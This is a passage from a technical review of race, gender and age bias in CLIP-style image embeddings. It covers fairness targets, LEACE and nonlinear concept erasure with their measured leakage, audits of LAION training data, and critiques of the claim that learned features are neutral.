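Hirota et al. and An et al. set the same target share for every group, while Gerych et al. and Lian et al. set each group's target to its share of the collection. Suppose a collection has 80 men and 20 women. Results that are half men and half women have a Max Skew of 0 under equal targets but 0.92 under the collection's shares, because women appear at 2.5 times their target share. Results that are 80% men score 0.47 under equal targets and 0 under the collection's shares.

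The target can be the collection's own gender shares or equal shares. If gender had no effect on the ranking, a search would on average return the collection's shares, so deviations from them measure what the model and query add. Deviations from equal shares also include imbalance that was already in the collection. A search service might want to correct that imbalance, but with equal shares as the target, a model that ignored gender completely would still get a poor score on an imbalanced collection.

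This matters most for age. The largest of FairFace's nine age bands contains about 30% of its faces, whereas an equal share would be 11%, so a random selection would have a Max Skew of about 99. SANER lowered age skew for adjectives from 111.1 to 96.0. If Hirota and colleagues used all nine bands, this apparently small improvement made the results about as balanced as a random selection. For race, the largest group has about 19% of the faces, so a random selection would score about 29, well below SANER's scores of 45.7 to 49.3.

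Equal targets also depend on how the labels divide people, and the embeddings can't be used to determine which division is right. FairFace has seven race labels, so each group's target is 14.3%, and East Asian and Southeast Asian faces together get 28.6%. If they shared one label, their target would be 16.7%. FairFace has no labels for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, so they have no target.

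A third option is to match each group's share in the world outside the collection. For "nurse", the target could be 87% women, the share among nurses in the United States, which would make the results realistic but repeat an existing imbalance. For "terrorist", no target makes sense when searching ordinary faces, because even with equal shares of every group, the search would still label innocent people as terrorists.

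### Balanced results from unchanged pictures

Projection, SANER, BendVLM and SEM change only the search phrase. The image embeddings stay the same, so a probe can predict race and gender from them as accurately as before. A search of the same collection with an unedited phrase will also return the same skewed results.

Editing image embeddings can balance search results without removing the category from the embeddings. A search uses only the images' scores along one direction, the query's. ViT-B/16's embeddings have 512 dimensions, so a category can have no effect on those scores and still be easy to read from the other 511 dimensions.

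## Whether erased information is gone

Researchers test whether an edit has removed a category by training new classifiers on the edited embeddings and checking whether any can still predict the category. Methods designed to pass this test are called concept erasure methods.

### What linear guardedness guarantees

Embeddings are linearly guarded against a category if no linear classifier can predict it with a lower average loss than one that gives everyone the same answer. *LEACE* (2023), whose erasure method several later studies use, proves that this happens exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

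The proof covers every convex loss, meaning one whose curve bends upward like a bowl, as the usual loss for logistic regression does. With such a loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. A linear classifier's average score for a group is also its score for the group's average embedding $m_z$. Together, these two facts give

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_z(w\cdot x+b)\mid z]\;\ge\;\ell_z(w\cdot m_z+b)$$

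where $\ell_z$ is the loss when the true group is *z*. If all groups have the same average *m*, the right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the score $w\cdot m+b$, so no linear classifier can beat a constant one. If two groups have different averages, a small weight along the difference lowers the loss, so the embeddings are not guarded.

### How LEACE equalises the averages

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the group averages equal while moving the embeddings as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. If μ is the average of all embeddings, the edited embedding is

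$$x'=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

The formula first subtracts μ from the embedding and multiplies the result by *W*, which whitens it. Whitening rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. *P* then picks out the part that lies along the differences between groups. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening for that part, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original embedding.

With two groups, *P* has only one direction. If δ is the difference between the groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the embeddings' numbers vary together, the formula becomes

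$$x'=x-\frac{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction scores the embedding along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the weight vector of a classic linear classifier. The edit then moves the embedding along $\delta$, the average shift from one group to the other. LEACE therefore uses both a probe's direction and a shift's direction, which Yao and colleagues warned against treating as the same.

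The invented example with four faces shows the effect. For age, δ is (1.5, 2).

| Face | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | (1, 1) | (2.1, 2.4) |
| Old woman | (2, 4) | (1.0, 2.7) |
| Young man | (5, 1) | (5.4, 1.6) |
| Old man | (7, 2) | (6.5, 1.3) |

Both age groups now average (3.75, 2). The average squared distance moved is 1.8, compared with 2.5 for a plain deletion along δ that keeps the overall average in place. But a rule with two cut-offs still recovers everyone's age, as was also true after plain deletion.

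LEACE removes at most six directions for FairFace's seven race labels, because once six group averages match the overall average, the seventh must match too.

### Equal averages with different spreads

A category can remain readable after its group averages become equal. Suppose an embedding has only one number, and two equally large groups, A and B, both average 0 on it. The numbers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B. A linear probe fitted to this number would learn a weight of 0. But people far from 0 in either direction are more likely to belong to B, as the exact odds show:

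$$\log\frac{P(B\mid x)}{P(A\mid x)}=\frac{4}{9}x^2-\log 3$$

A linear probe on $x^2$ instead of $x$ has an AUROC of 0.80 and classifies 74% of people correctly. A neural network can learn a similar rule from $x$ alone.

Linear guardedness is also defined in terms of loss, not accuracy. The linear rule that assigns everyone above 1.57 to group B and everyone else to group A is right 62% of the time here. Training a probe in the usual way would not produce this rule, because that training minimizes a convex loss and accuracy is not one.

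### What a neural network recovers from CLIP and SigLIP

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much LEACE leaves behind in face embeddings. They tested CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, an image-only model that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Each embedding had 768 numbers. They took CLIP's embeddings from just before its final step, which projects images into the space they share with text.

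The pictures came from CelebA, which labels each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The researchers formed 85 pairs of attributes, and in each pair they aimed to erase one attribute while preserving the ability to recognise the other. In one pair, they aimed to erase "young" and preserve recognition of heavy makeup. CelebA has no race label, so the experiment can't test race. The attribute to erase is "male" or "young" in only a few pairs, and in most it is an attribute such as earrings, hair colour or a big nose.

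The data was split by person, and the classifiers trained to recover an attribute were trained on different people from those used to fit LEACE. The table gives the range, across the four encoders, of the average AUROC over the 85 pairs.

| Classifier after LEACE | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The pictures used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
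| Small neural network | New people | 0.863–0.903 |

In the top row, the probe also trained on the pictures used to fit LEACE. Its score is exactly 0.5 by construction, so it is not evidence that the attribute is gone. On new people, the group averages are no longer exactly equal, because the researchers estimated them from a limited sample. He and colleagues give a rough upper guide to the AUROC that a linear classifier could then reach:

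$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the embedding, *n* the number of pictures used to fit LEACE, and *p* the share of pictures with the attribute. Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With *d* = 768, about 93,000 pictures and *p* = 0.2, the result is 0.56. Sampling error could therefore explain all of the remaining linear signal.

It can't account for the scores of the neural network, which had only two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. The researchers also tested classifiers among people with the same task label. LEACE left 96.3% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing in CLIP and 95.5% in SigLIP.

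### Erasing race from X-rays and face-recognition embeddings

Nobody appears to have run this test for race on CLIP's or SigLIP's embeddings of faces. In an early erasure experiment on images, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) edited the raw pixels of CelebA faces to remove smiles and glasses. There are results for race on two other kinds of image embedding, those of chest X-rays and those used in face recognition.

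Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase self-reported race, sex and age together from chest X-ray embeddings. The table gives the AUROC before and after erasure for the contrastive encoder BiomedCLIP and the image-only encoder RAD-DINO.

| Encoder | Category | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.70 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.59 |
| | Sex | 0.89 → 0.56 | 0.91 → 0.79 |
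| | Age | 0.75 → 0.44 | 0.82 → 0.56 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.80 → 0.54 | 0.80 → 0.67 |
| | Sex | 1.00 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| | Age | 0.87 → 0.51 | 0.85 → 0.69 |

After LEACE, the neural network kept about half of its advantage over guessing for race in both encoders, and nearly all of it for sex in RAD-DINO. LEACE therefore hid race better than sex, although race was also harder to read before erasure, and a larger network might recover more.

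The researchers fitted LEACE to single X-rays but tested the probes on each patient's average, which they suggest may explain why some linear information about sex remained. They also fitted LEACE on all patients, including those in the probes' test data. If two groups have equal averages overall, any difference between them in one part of the data must be reversed in the rest. A probe trained on one part may then rank the other part backwards, which could explain why BiomedCLIP's linear score for age fell below 0.5.

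The edit lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by about 0.02 in BiomedCLIP and 0.01 in RAD-DINO. In BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients in how often classifiers wrongly classified them as healthy fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points, but this could be chance because there were only three training runs. The gap barely changed in RAD-DINO.

A neural network could still predict ethnicity and gender from face-recognition embeddings almost as accurately after LEACE was applied. *TEMPER* tested embeddings from ArcFace, a method that trains networks to tell whether two photographs show the same person. With four ethnicity labels, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's balanced accuracy from 41.2% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but lowered the neural network's only from 90.0% to 89.5%. For gender, the linear classifier dropped from 65.1% to 48.0%, while the network stayed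 at about 96%.

The linear classifier did much worse than the network even before the edit, so most of the information about ethnicity in these embeddings was already nonlinear. CLIP may be different, since linear probes on its embeddings recognise race about as well as a network trained to predict FairFace's labels. Removing six directions might therefore hide more information about race in CLIP's embeddings than in ArcFace's. Repeating He and colleagues' experiment on CLIP with FairFace's race labels would test this.

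*TEMPER* also gives a reason why complete erasure can be impossible. If an embedding identifies a person, and each person has one ethnicity label, the embedding also determines the label. An attacker with a labelled picture of the same person could look up the label. Complete erasure would therefore require making some people harder to tell apart.

### Why erasure can conflict with a task

A classifier for one trait can reveal information about a category that is correlated with it. Suppose 60% of the young people in a collection wear heavy makeup, compared with 30% of the older people. A perfect classifier for heavy makeup gives a score of 1 to everyone who wears it and 0 to everyone else, so its average score is 0.6 for young people and 0.3 for older people. If a linear classifier can produce these scores from the embeddings, the two age groups must have different average embeddings, so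 the embeddings are not linearly guarded against age.

He and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Let $g_1$ be the average score of people with the task label and $g_0$ the average score of people without it, and suppose these averages are the same in both age groups. Let β be the difference between the age groups in how common the task label is, which is 0.3 in the example. The average scores of the two age groups then differ by

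$$\beta\,(g_1-g_0)$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be 0, which happens only if the task and the category are unrelated (β = 0) or the score carries no average signal about the task ($g_1=g_0$). If the task and the category are related and the embeddings keep a linear signal for the task, erasing age across the whole population and erasing it within each task group can't both succeed.

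The next table shows the scores after an edit that lowers every young person's score by 0.15 and raises every older person's by 0.15. The edit equalises the overall averages but keeps the gap of 1 between people with and without makeup.

| Age group | No makeup | Makeup | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Older | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.45 |

The overall average scores no longer differ by age, but anyone who knows whether a person wears makeup can now use the score to guess their age. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, the information an embedding gives about a category beyond what the task label reveals. The edit also makes the task harder, because the gap in scores between a young person with makeup and an older person without it has shrunk from 1 to 0.7.

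The conflict remains under stronger erasure. He and colleagues prove a similar result for embeddings that are completely independent of the category, so that no classifier can use them to predict it. If the category is associated with the task label and the embeddings still help predict that label, anyone who knows the label can use the embeddings to learn something about the category.

Conditional leakage is possible even when the task label and the category are unrelated. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides each one, and the embedding records only whether the two flips match. The embedding alone gives no information about the category, but together with the task label it reveals the category completely.

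### Erasing a category within each task group

He and colleagues' alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalises the averages separately among people with and without the task label. In the makeup example, it would make young and older people's average embeddings equal among those who wear makeup, and also among those who don't. It uses the LEACE formula, but *P* now covers the difference in averages within each task group, so it removes up to two directions. Fitting it requires task and category labels, but the resulting edit is the same for every picture and needs no labels.

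The researchers tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated, as about 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings.

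| Classifier | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused in the linear probe, with about the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither method stopped a neural network from detecting the tube. LEACE also reduced a neural network's accuracy on the task much less than a linear probe's, so both its protection and the accuracy loss it causes apply mainly to linear classifiers.

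The last row of the table shows that the LEACE-edited embeddings reveal information beyond the diagnosis. An ordinary privacy check would have missed this leak, because a classifier using the edited embeddings of all patients predicted a chest tube with an AUROC of only 0.804, compared with 0.886 for the diagnosis alone.

On CelebA, the benefits were smaller because most pairs were only weakly associated. Most of the accuracy that the task's linear probe lost with LEACE came from comparisons between people who differed on the erased attribute. This part of the loss averaged 0.011 to 0.014 with LEACE and 0.004 to 0.007 with TC-LEACE, but the improvement was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss.

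Another common edit, which subtracts each group's average shift from its members' embeddings, made the leakage worse. Kim and colleagues used much the same edit to test whether X-ray classifiers depended on race. In BiomedCLIP, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.803 to 0.946. The edit uses each patient's own label, so it can add information about that label. In the makeup example, subtracting 0.3 from every young person's score would equalise the age groups' overall averages, but young people with makeup would then score 0.7 and older people with makeup 1, whereas both scored 1 before the edit.

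This matters when the task is associated with race. He et al. suggest that erasing race or sex from medical embeddings across the whole population would also suppress real differences in disease prevalence between groups. TC-LEACE would keep those differences, so it would leave some linear information about race in the embeddings.

### Nonlinear erasure

A method has to make the groups' whole distributions alike, including their spreads and shapes, to prevent nonlinear classifiers from identifying a category. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does this by projecting embeddings onto fewer dimensions, in which the groups' distributions match more closely. On a collection of short biographies, a classifier identified gender from the unedited embeddings 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Keeping fewer dimensions erased more of the category but also harmed other content, and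 beyond a certain point further reductions did much more harm while erasing little more. For race in tweets, the method was competitive with earlier ones but did not beat them.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use two neural networks. An encoder *e* turns each embedding *x* into an erased version *z*, and a decoder *d* rebuilds the original from *z* and the category label *c*. The training loss is

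$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i),c_i)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(Z,C)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. HSIC measures statistical dependence between the erased embeddings and the category, including nonlinear dependence, and λ sets the weight of the HSIC term. Because the decoder receives the label separately, *z* can omit the label and still contain everything else the reconstruction needs. Giving the decoder a different label changes an embedding's category without requiring the change to be the same for everyone.

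The researchers tested the method on biographies by erasing gender and predicting each person's profession. They compared it with Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, at about the same gender accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for embeddings from four language models. The range for Obliviator covers versions trained with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
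|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

For three of the four models, predictions of gender from the embeddings were within five points of guessing, and predictions of profession were still fairly accurate. Simai and colleagues also tested erasing race from tweets, where their method matched or beat the version of Obliviator that uses task labels. But the race labels came from the dialect of the tweets, not from the writers, so the experiment measured how well the method erased signs of dialect.

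Simai and colleagues prove that a method with both perfect reconstruction and complete independence would remove only the category. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is unrelated to the category. Biographies don't meet this condition, because some professions have many more women than others. No method could erase gender completely and still predict professions perfectly, since a person's profession alone gives some information about their gender. Training may also fail to achieve the perfect reconstruction and complete independence that the proof requires.

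These tests all used text, but *TEMPER* compared several linear and nonlinear erasure methods on face-recognition embeddings. Its own method projects each embedding onto fewer dimensions and trains the projection to confuse a neural network that predicts the category. The face-recognition system was set to wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Without erasure, it correctly matched 97.6% of pairs showing the same person. When erasure reduced the accuracy of predicting ethnicity to 27.5% or less, close to guessing, it matched 79.6% of those pairs with the new method and at most 20.8% with earlier methods.

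Much of this erasure came from reducing the number of dimensions. Keeping only the 22 directions along which the embeddings vary most, without using any labels, lowered gender accuracy from 96.0% to 58.4%. Training against a classifier, with the same number of dimensions, lowered it further, to 52.2%. An edit can also look successful because it has damaged the embeddings as a whole. One earlier method brought gender accuracy close to chance, but the system then matched fewer than 0.1% of genuine pairs.

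Nonlinear erasure can also fail against a classifier that was not used in training. In one variant of *TEMPER*'s method, the classifier used during training identified gender correctly at most 51.8% of the time, but a new network trained afterwards did so at least 62.2% of the time. How much a classifier can recover also depends on its training data. In one version of the edited embeddings, classifiers trained on a different photo collection from the one used for testing identified ethnicity with 36.2% accuracy, while classifiers trained on other people from the test collection reached 53.4%.

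## Where the categories come from, and the claim that features are neutral

Classifiers can recover race, gender and age from embeddings, often even after attempts to erase them, although nobody designed the models to represent these categories. One could therefore argue that the features are neutral, because training derives them from statistics without anyone's intent, and what a system learns without intent carries no politics. On this view, politics enters only when people use the model, for example to rank job applicants.

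Whether the argument works depends partly on where the statistics come from. Researchers can examine this directly, because some large training collections are public.

### Counting people in the training data

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million pictures paired with text from the web, and researchers have used it to train several open versions of CLIP. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in these pictures. They had three generative models label a sample, then trained SigLIP classifiers, mostly on pictures where all three agreed, and ran the classifiers on the whole collection.

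Two people checked 648 of the pictures. On race, the classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.

Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. For more than half of the people, the classifier found no clear sign of race.

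The researchers then selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of these pictures with its usual share. The table gives the change in percent. The last column shows the percentage of faces that OpenAI's CLIP gave a crime-related label in the 2021 audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

| Group | Change in share with crime words | Crime-related label from CLIP |
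|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206 | 19.7 |
| Black | +51 | 16.4 |
| Southeast Asian | +20 | 4.4 |
| Latino | +19 | 10.8 |
| South Asian | +13 | 24.4 |
| White | −22 | 24.9 |
| East Asian | −22 | 1.3 |

Girrbach and colleagues say their counts confirm the earlier audit. The counts do match it on gender. Men's share was 57% higher than usual with crime words, and CLIP gave men crime-related labels more often than women. For race, however, the two columns have a rank correlation close to zero. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on a different dataset, which is not public, and the audit's results depended on which other labels were available. The counts therefore can't explain the racial pattern in that audit.

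Girrbach and colleagues also looked for topics that were unusually common in descriptions of each group. Descriptions of Middle Eastern men were more likely to mention weapons and the military, while those of White people were more likely to mention general topics such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. The researchers take this as a sign that White people are the default in the collection. However, a generative model wrote the descriptions, so some of these associations may come from that model instead of the original data.

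### How much of a model's bias the counts predict

To test whether such counts predict a model's associations, Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word *c*, they took the pictures with *c* in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share *f(c)* that showed women. They then measured how much closer the word was to women's pictures than to men's in CLIP, as an effect size *d(c)*, and fitted a straight line:

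$$d(c)\approx a+b\,f(c)$$

R², the share of the variation in *d* between words that the line accounts for, was 0.71 when the researchers tested CLIP on pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 on two other picture collections. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on related data, it was 0.63 and 0.64.

Girrbach and colleagues describe this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias, but R² doesn't measure how large the bias is. A model with twice the effect size for every word would have the same R². The remaining 30–40% doesn't have to come from the model either, since some of it may be measurement error or indirect links between words in the captions. For instance, "engineer" could become associated with men through captions that contain both "engineer" and "boss", if "boss" mostly appears with pictures of men.

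The fit is also a correlation, so showing that the counts cause the bias would require changing the data and training a new model. The best evidence that simple counts predict a model's associations concerns only gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the words with pictures of people who were not White.

### Comparing 131 models

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 association tests on each model, measuring, for example, whether pictures or names of White people were closer to pleasant things than those of Black people. They then used a regression to estimate how the effect sizes varied with the training data, the network's design and size, and the size of the dataset.

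Only the choice of training data had a statistically significant effect. The researchers compared each family of datasets with CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". Effect sizes were on average 0.31 higher for models trained on MetaCLIP's data, 0.33 higher for LAION and 0.61 higher for DFN, a family of datasets filtered by neural networks.

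These figures measure more than social bias, because the 26 tests include flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. Those tests gave the largest effects, and the effects were stronger in models that performed better on other tasks. A higher average may therefore partly reflect that a model has learned more about things such as flowers. For race, the direction of the effect varied. When the tests compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average effect was the opposite of the usual human bias.

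### When one model selects the next model's data

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to choose the contents of its LAION-400M dataset. It computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its text, and kept only pairs that scored at least 0.3. CLIP's associations therefore influenced the data that later models learned from.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of filter on part of CommonPool, a collection of web pictures paired with text, built for the DataComp benchmark. The filter kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity (a cut-off of 0.243). They used a commercial face-analysis program to label gender in about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. These figures and the reported gap of 3.8 percentage points in the share kept imply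 that the filter kept about 29% of the pictures of men and 25% of those of women.

English made up 35.5% of the text in a sample from the collection, and the filter kept 48% of the English text, so English must have made up about 57% of what remained. The filter also removed text with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than text with other identity words.

The pattern for race was different. To label each face by race, Hong and colleagues found its nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space among portraits from the Chicago Face Database, and used the race that the people in those portraits had reported. The filter kept pictures of faces labelled Black most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian. White faces made up about two thirds of the pictures before filtering, so the filter did not simply favour the largest group. The labels are uncertain, though, because they come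 from the same model as the filter. If CLIP places some Asian faces near portraits of White people, the audit counts them as White.

These differences don't show that the filter responds to race or gender itself. Websites that often show one group may also have better captions, and even an unbiased filter would keep more of their pictures. But the next model learns from the pictures that remain, so the effect on it is the same whatever the cause.

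The imbalance doesn't automatically grow with each generation of models, because the surplus of men starts again at 42.1% if a new model filters fresh web data. Filtering will raise it above 63.9% only if the new model favours men's pictures more strongly than CLIP did. The large effect sizes for DFN are compatible with such growth, but a direct test would need to follow the same associations through several rounds of filtering and training.

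### Choices made before training

Before any filtering, someone has to decide which pictures to collect. OpenAI did this with a list of search terms. Meta's later model, MetaCLIP, uses a similar list of 500,000 terms, which Meta published. Munn and Badri (2025), in *Culture machine*, examined Meta's list by hand and with simple counts.

Nearly two thirds of the first 100,000 entries were in English, although the sample contained more than 110 languages. The full list had 156 terms related to democracy, 92 to colonialism and 38 to feminism, and 1,585 entries for films. Munn and Badri argue that such lists define what counts as culture through "decisions that never register as decisions". They did not analyse words for race or test how an entry affects the model, so their study shows that people made selections but not how these affected race directions.

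OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per term may be a sensible way to cover many subjects, but it also makes word frequencies in the training data differ from those on the web. If two million captions on the web contained one word and 10,000 contained another, the first word would be 200 times as common on the web but only twice as common in the training data.

### How much of the neutrality argument survives

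Nobody designed a race direction in CLIP, but people chose the list, the limits, the filter and its cut-off, usually to improve accuracy on tests such as ImageNet. The comparison of 131 models suggests that data choices affect associations more than network design does.

Whether unintended features are political depends on what "politics" means. If it means someone's aims, these features are neutral almost by definition, though they could still put one group at a disadvantage. If it includes unequal effects on groups, the claim that they are neutral is false. For example, a filter can remove non-English text from the training data even if its designers only wanted accurate captions.

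An embedding is partly like a census, which records an imbalance without endorsing it, because the same gender direction can help an auditor find discrimination or help an employer practise it. But census officials publish what they counted, whereas a direction linking Middle Eastern faces with crime could reflect news coverage, the choice of photographs or the wording of captions, and we can't tell which from the direction alone.

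Even if politics entered a model only through its use, that would not make the next model's features neutral, because people can use one model to select another's training data. Researchers used CLIP this way for image generators with millions of users, although OpenAI's documentation placed all deployed uses of CLIP outside its intended scope.

### Race "dissolved" in feature space

Most of this evidence concerns the content of training data. In *A Sign That Spells*, Offert and Phan (2022) criticize the model instead, and they develop the argument in a 2024 article with the same main title. Their central idea is semantic compression, which means turning pictures into points in a feature space.

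Ordinary compression relies on repetition. In a picture of a tomato, red is the most common colour, so a program can save space by giving red a short code. A semantic compressor such as CLIP instead gives every picture an embedding of the same length. An embedding has meaning only through its closeness to other embeddings, such as those of other tomato pictures.

Offert and Phan argue that this process "dissolves" race into relations between numbers. When a model later produces a picture or a label, race reappears as a concept that seems to have no history or politics. They call such rebuilt concepts "machinic" and stress that these are not necessarily simpler or worse than human ones. They also argue that whiteness remains the unmarked default after this process.

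Offert and Phan also argue that criticism of datasets is reaching its limits, because nobody can look through billions of pictures without a model's help. Girrbach and colleagues' annotation of LAION-400M shows that researchers can still audit hundreds of millions of images. But their audit relied on SigLIP and three generative models, which supports part of Offert and Phan's argument.

Offert and Phan's account of the technology is less reliable in places. They say that OpenAI's CLIP learned from the LAION datasets, but CLIP came first and was used to help select the data in them. They also argue that distances in high-dimensional spaces become hard to interpret. This can happen, but a linear probe can still detect race where nearest neighbours fail, as the chest X-rays showed.

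### Words added to users' prompts

Their main example is DALL·E 2, an image generator released by OpenAI in April 2022 that used CLIP to connect text with pictures. On 18 July, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company said users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. It did not explain how the technique worked. A 12-fold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

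The same day, the Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" or "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding identity words to some prompts without showing them to users. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI had fixed "not … the model but the user".

The signs are good evidence that the system added words, though they don't rule out other changes. OpenAI later used a similar method openly in DALL·E 3, where ChatGPT rewrites the user's prompt and displays the new version. When Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer holding a blank sign, ChatGPT changed the request to specify a young East Asian male lawyer.

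In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Critics called this an overcorrection, but Offert and Phan argue that it was an undercorrection, because adding diversity to every scene hides the historical injustices that made the correction necessary.

The episode also limits what "dissolved" can mean. Adding "black" to a prompt changes the people in a picture only if the generator already links the word to how people look. The system must therefore have encoded race in a form that words could invoke, even though ordinary prompts mostly produced White people.

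### A common measure for pictures and words

In *Vector Media* (2026), Impett and Offert extend this criticism from race to feature spaces in general. They argue that bias lies in the logic of representation as well as in what a model represents. In a 2025 talk based on the book, they introduced the term "neural exchange value" for the value a cultural object gains by becoming comparable with everything else in the same embedding space.

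For example, the filter that Hong and colleagues studied gives every picture, whether a family photograph or an advertisement, a single score for how closely it matches its text, and keeps those that score above 0.243. Pictures from stock-photo websites passed far more often than those from any other category of website. Photographs with short, literal captions therefore rank highly in this system, regardless of their value to people.

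"Exchange value" is a term from Karl Marx. *Real Abstraction Without Exchange* (Berry, 2026) reports that Impett and Offert found a direct link to it in the 1977 doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Marx argued that goods must share some property for people to exchange them at a price. Hinton reasoned that competing interpretations of a picture must also share a property for a program to score them against each other, and he proposed probability.

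Berry concludes that the logic of commodity exchange was built into the technology from the start. The thesis shows that Hinton borrowed an idea from Marx, but he used it to compare hypotheses by their probability, not pictures by the closeness of their embeddings. Even if CLIP's method came directly from that idea, we would still need evidence about CLIP itself to know how it treats race.

### What the critique predicts

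If whiteness is the default, models should produce or favour White people when nobody mentions race. Offert and Phan cite a study in which DALL·E 2 showed people who looked white and male 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO". Wolfe and colleagues' morphing experiments, in which "White" acted as the default, are also consistent with this. But these results may have a simpler explanation. White people are by far the largest labelled group in LAION-400M, and captions may rarely mention that someone is White.

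If the imbalance comes from the data, a model trained on equal numbers of pictures of each group, with comparable captions, should have little or no default, whereas some default should remain if the imbalance comes from the logic of representation. Girrbach and colleagues recommend experiments with rebalanced data, which could help show which explanation is right for race.

The comparison of 131 models can't settle whether the training method itself produces bias. It found no significant effect of network design, but all the models learned to place pictures and text in a shared space. If that method produced a bias, every model would have it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

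Offert and Phan's account also suggests that a model's own concepts need not match official racial categories. CLIP's region neurons fit this well, and a search that selects features by racial labels could miss these neurons. The differences between models on Boisnard's political axes are weaker support because of the doubts about where zero lies on those axes.

### What a successful probe shows

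The critique could become impossible to refute, because critics could say that race has dissolved if a probe fails to find it, and that the model has rebuilt it if the probe succeeds. To avoid this, critics have to specify what is lost.

Probes can recover race from an embedding, so the claim that the categories are "dissolved" is false if it means that nobody can do this. It could still be true if it means that the embedding doesn't preserve a category's history. A probe's weights can reproduce FairFace's seven labels without containing any information about why the US Census Bureau uses some of these groups or why Kärkkäinen and Joo split others.

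The probe's score measures only how well it recovers the annotators' labels, but those labels must correspond to visible patterns that annotators and caption writers both recognise. CLIP can sort faces using phrases alone, without training on FairFace's labels, though less accurately than the probe. And if someone assigned racial labels at random, no probe could predict the labels of new people better than chance. The shared patterns don't make the groups natural divisions of humanity, and two people looking at the same picture still often disagree about which label fits.

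### Why audits need the categories

The best practical reply to the critique is that researchers need to identify groups to find unequal treatment. Hiding the categories would leave that treatment in place and make it harder to detect. Without labels for race, Girrbach and colleagues could not have counted who appears with crime words. Hong and colleagues used CLIP's own representation of race to audit CLIP as a filter. BendVLM needs images labeled by group to balance search results.

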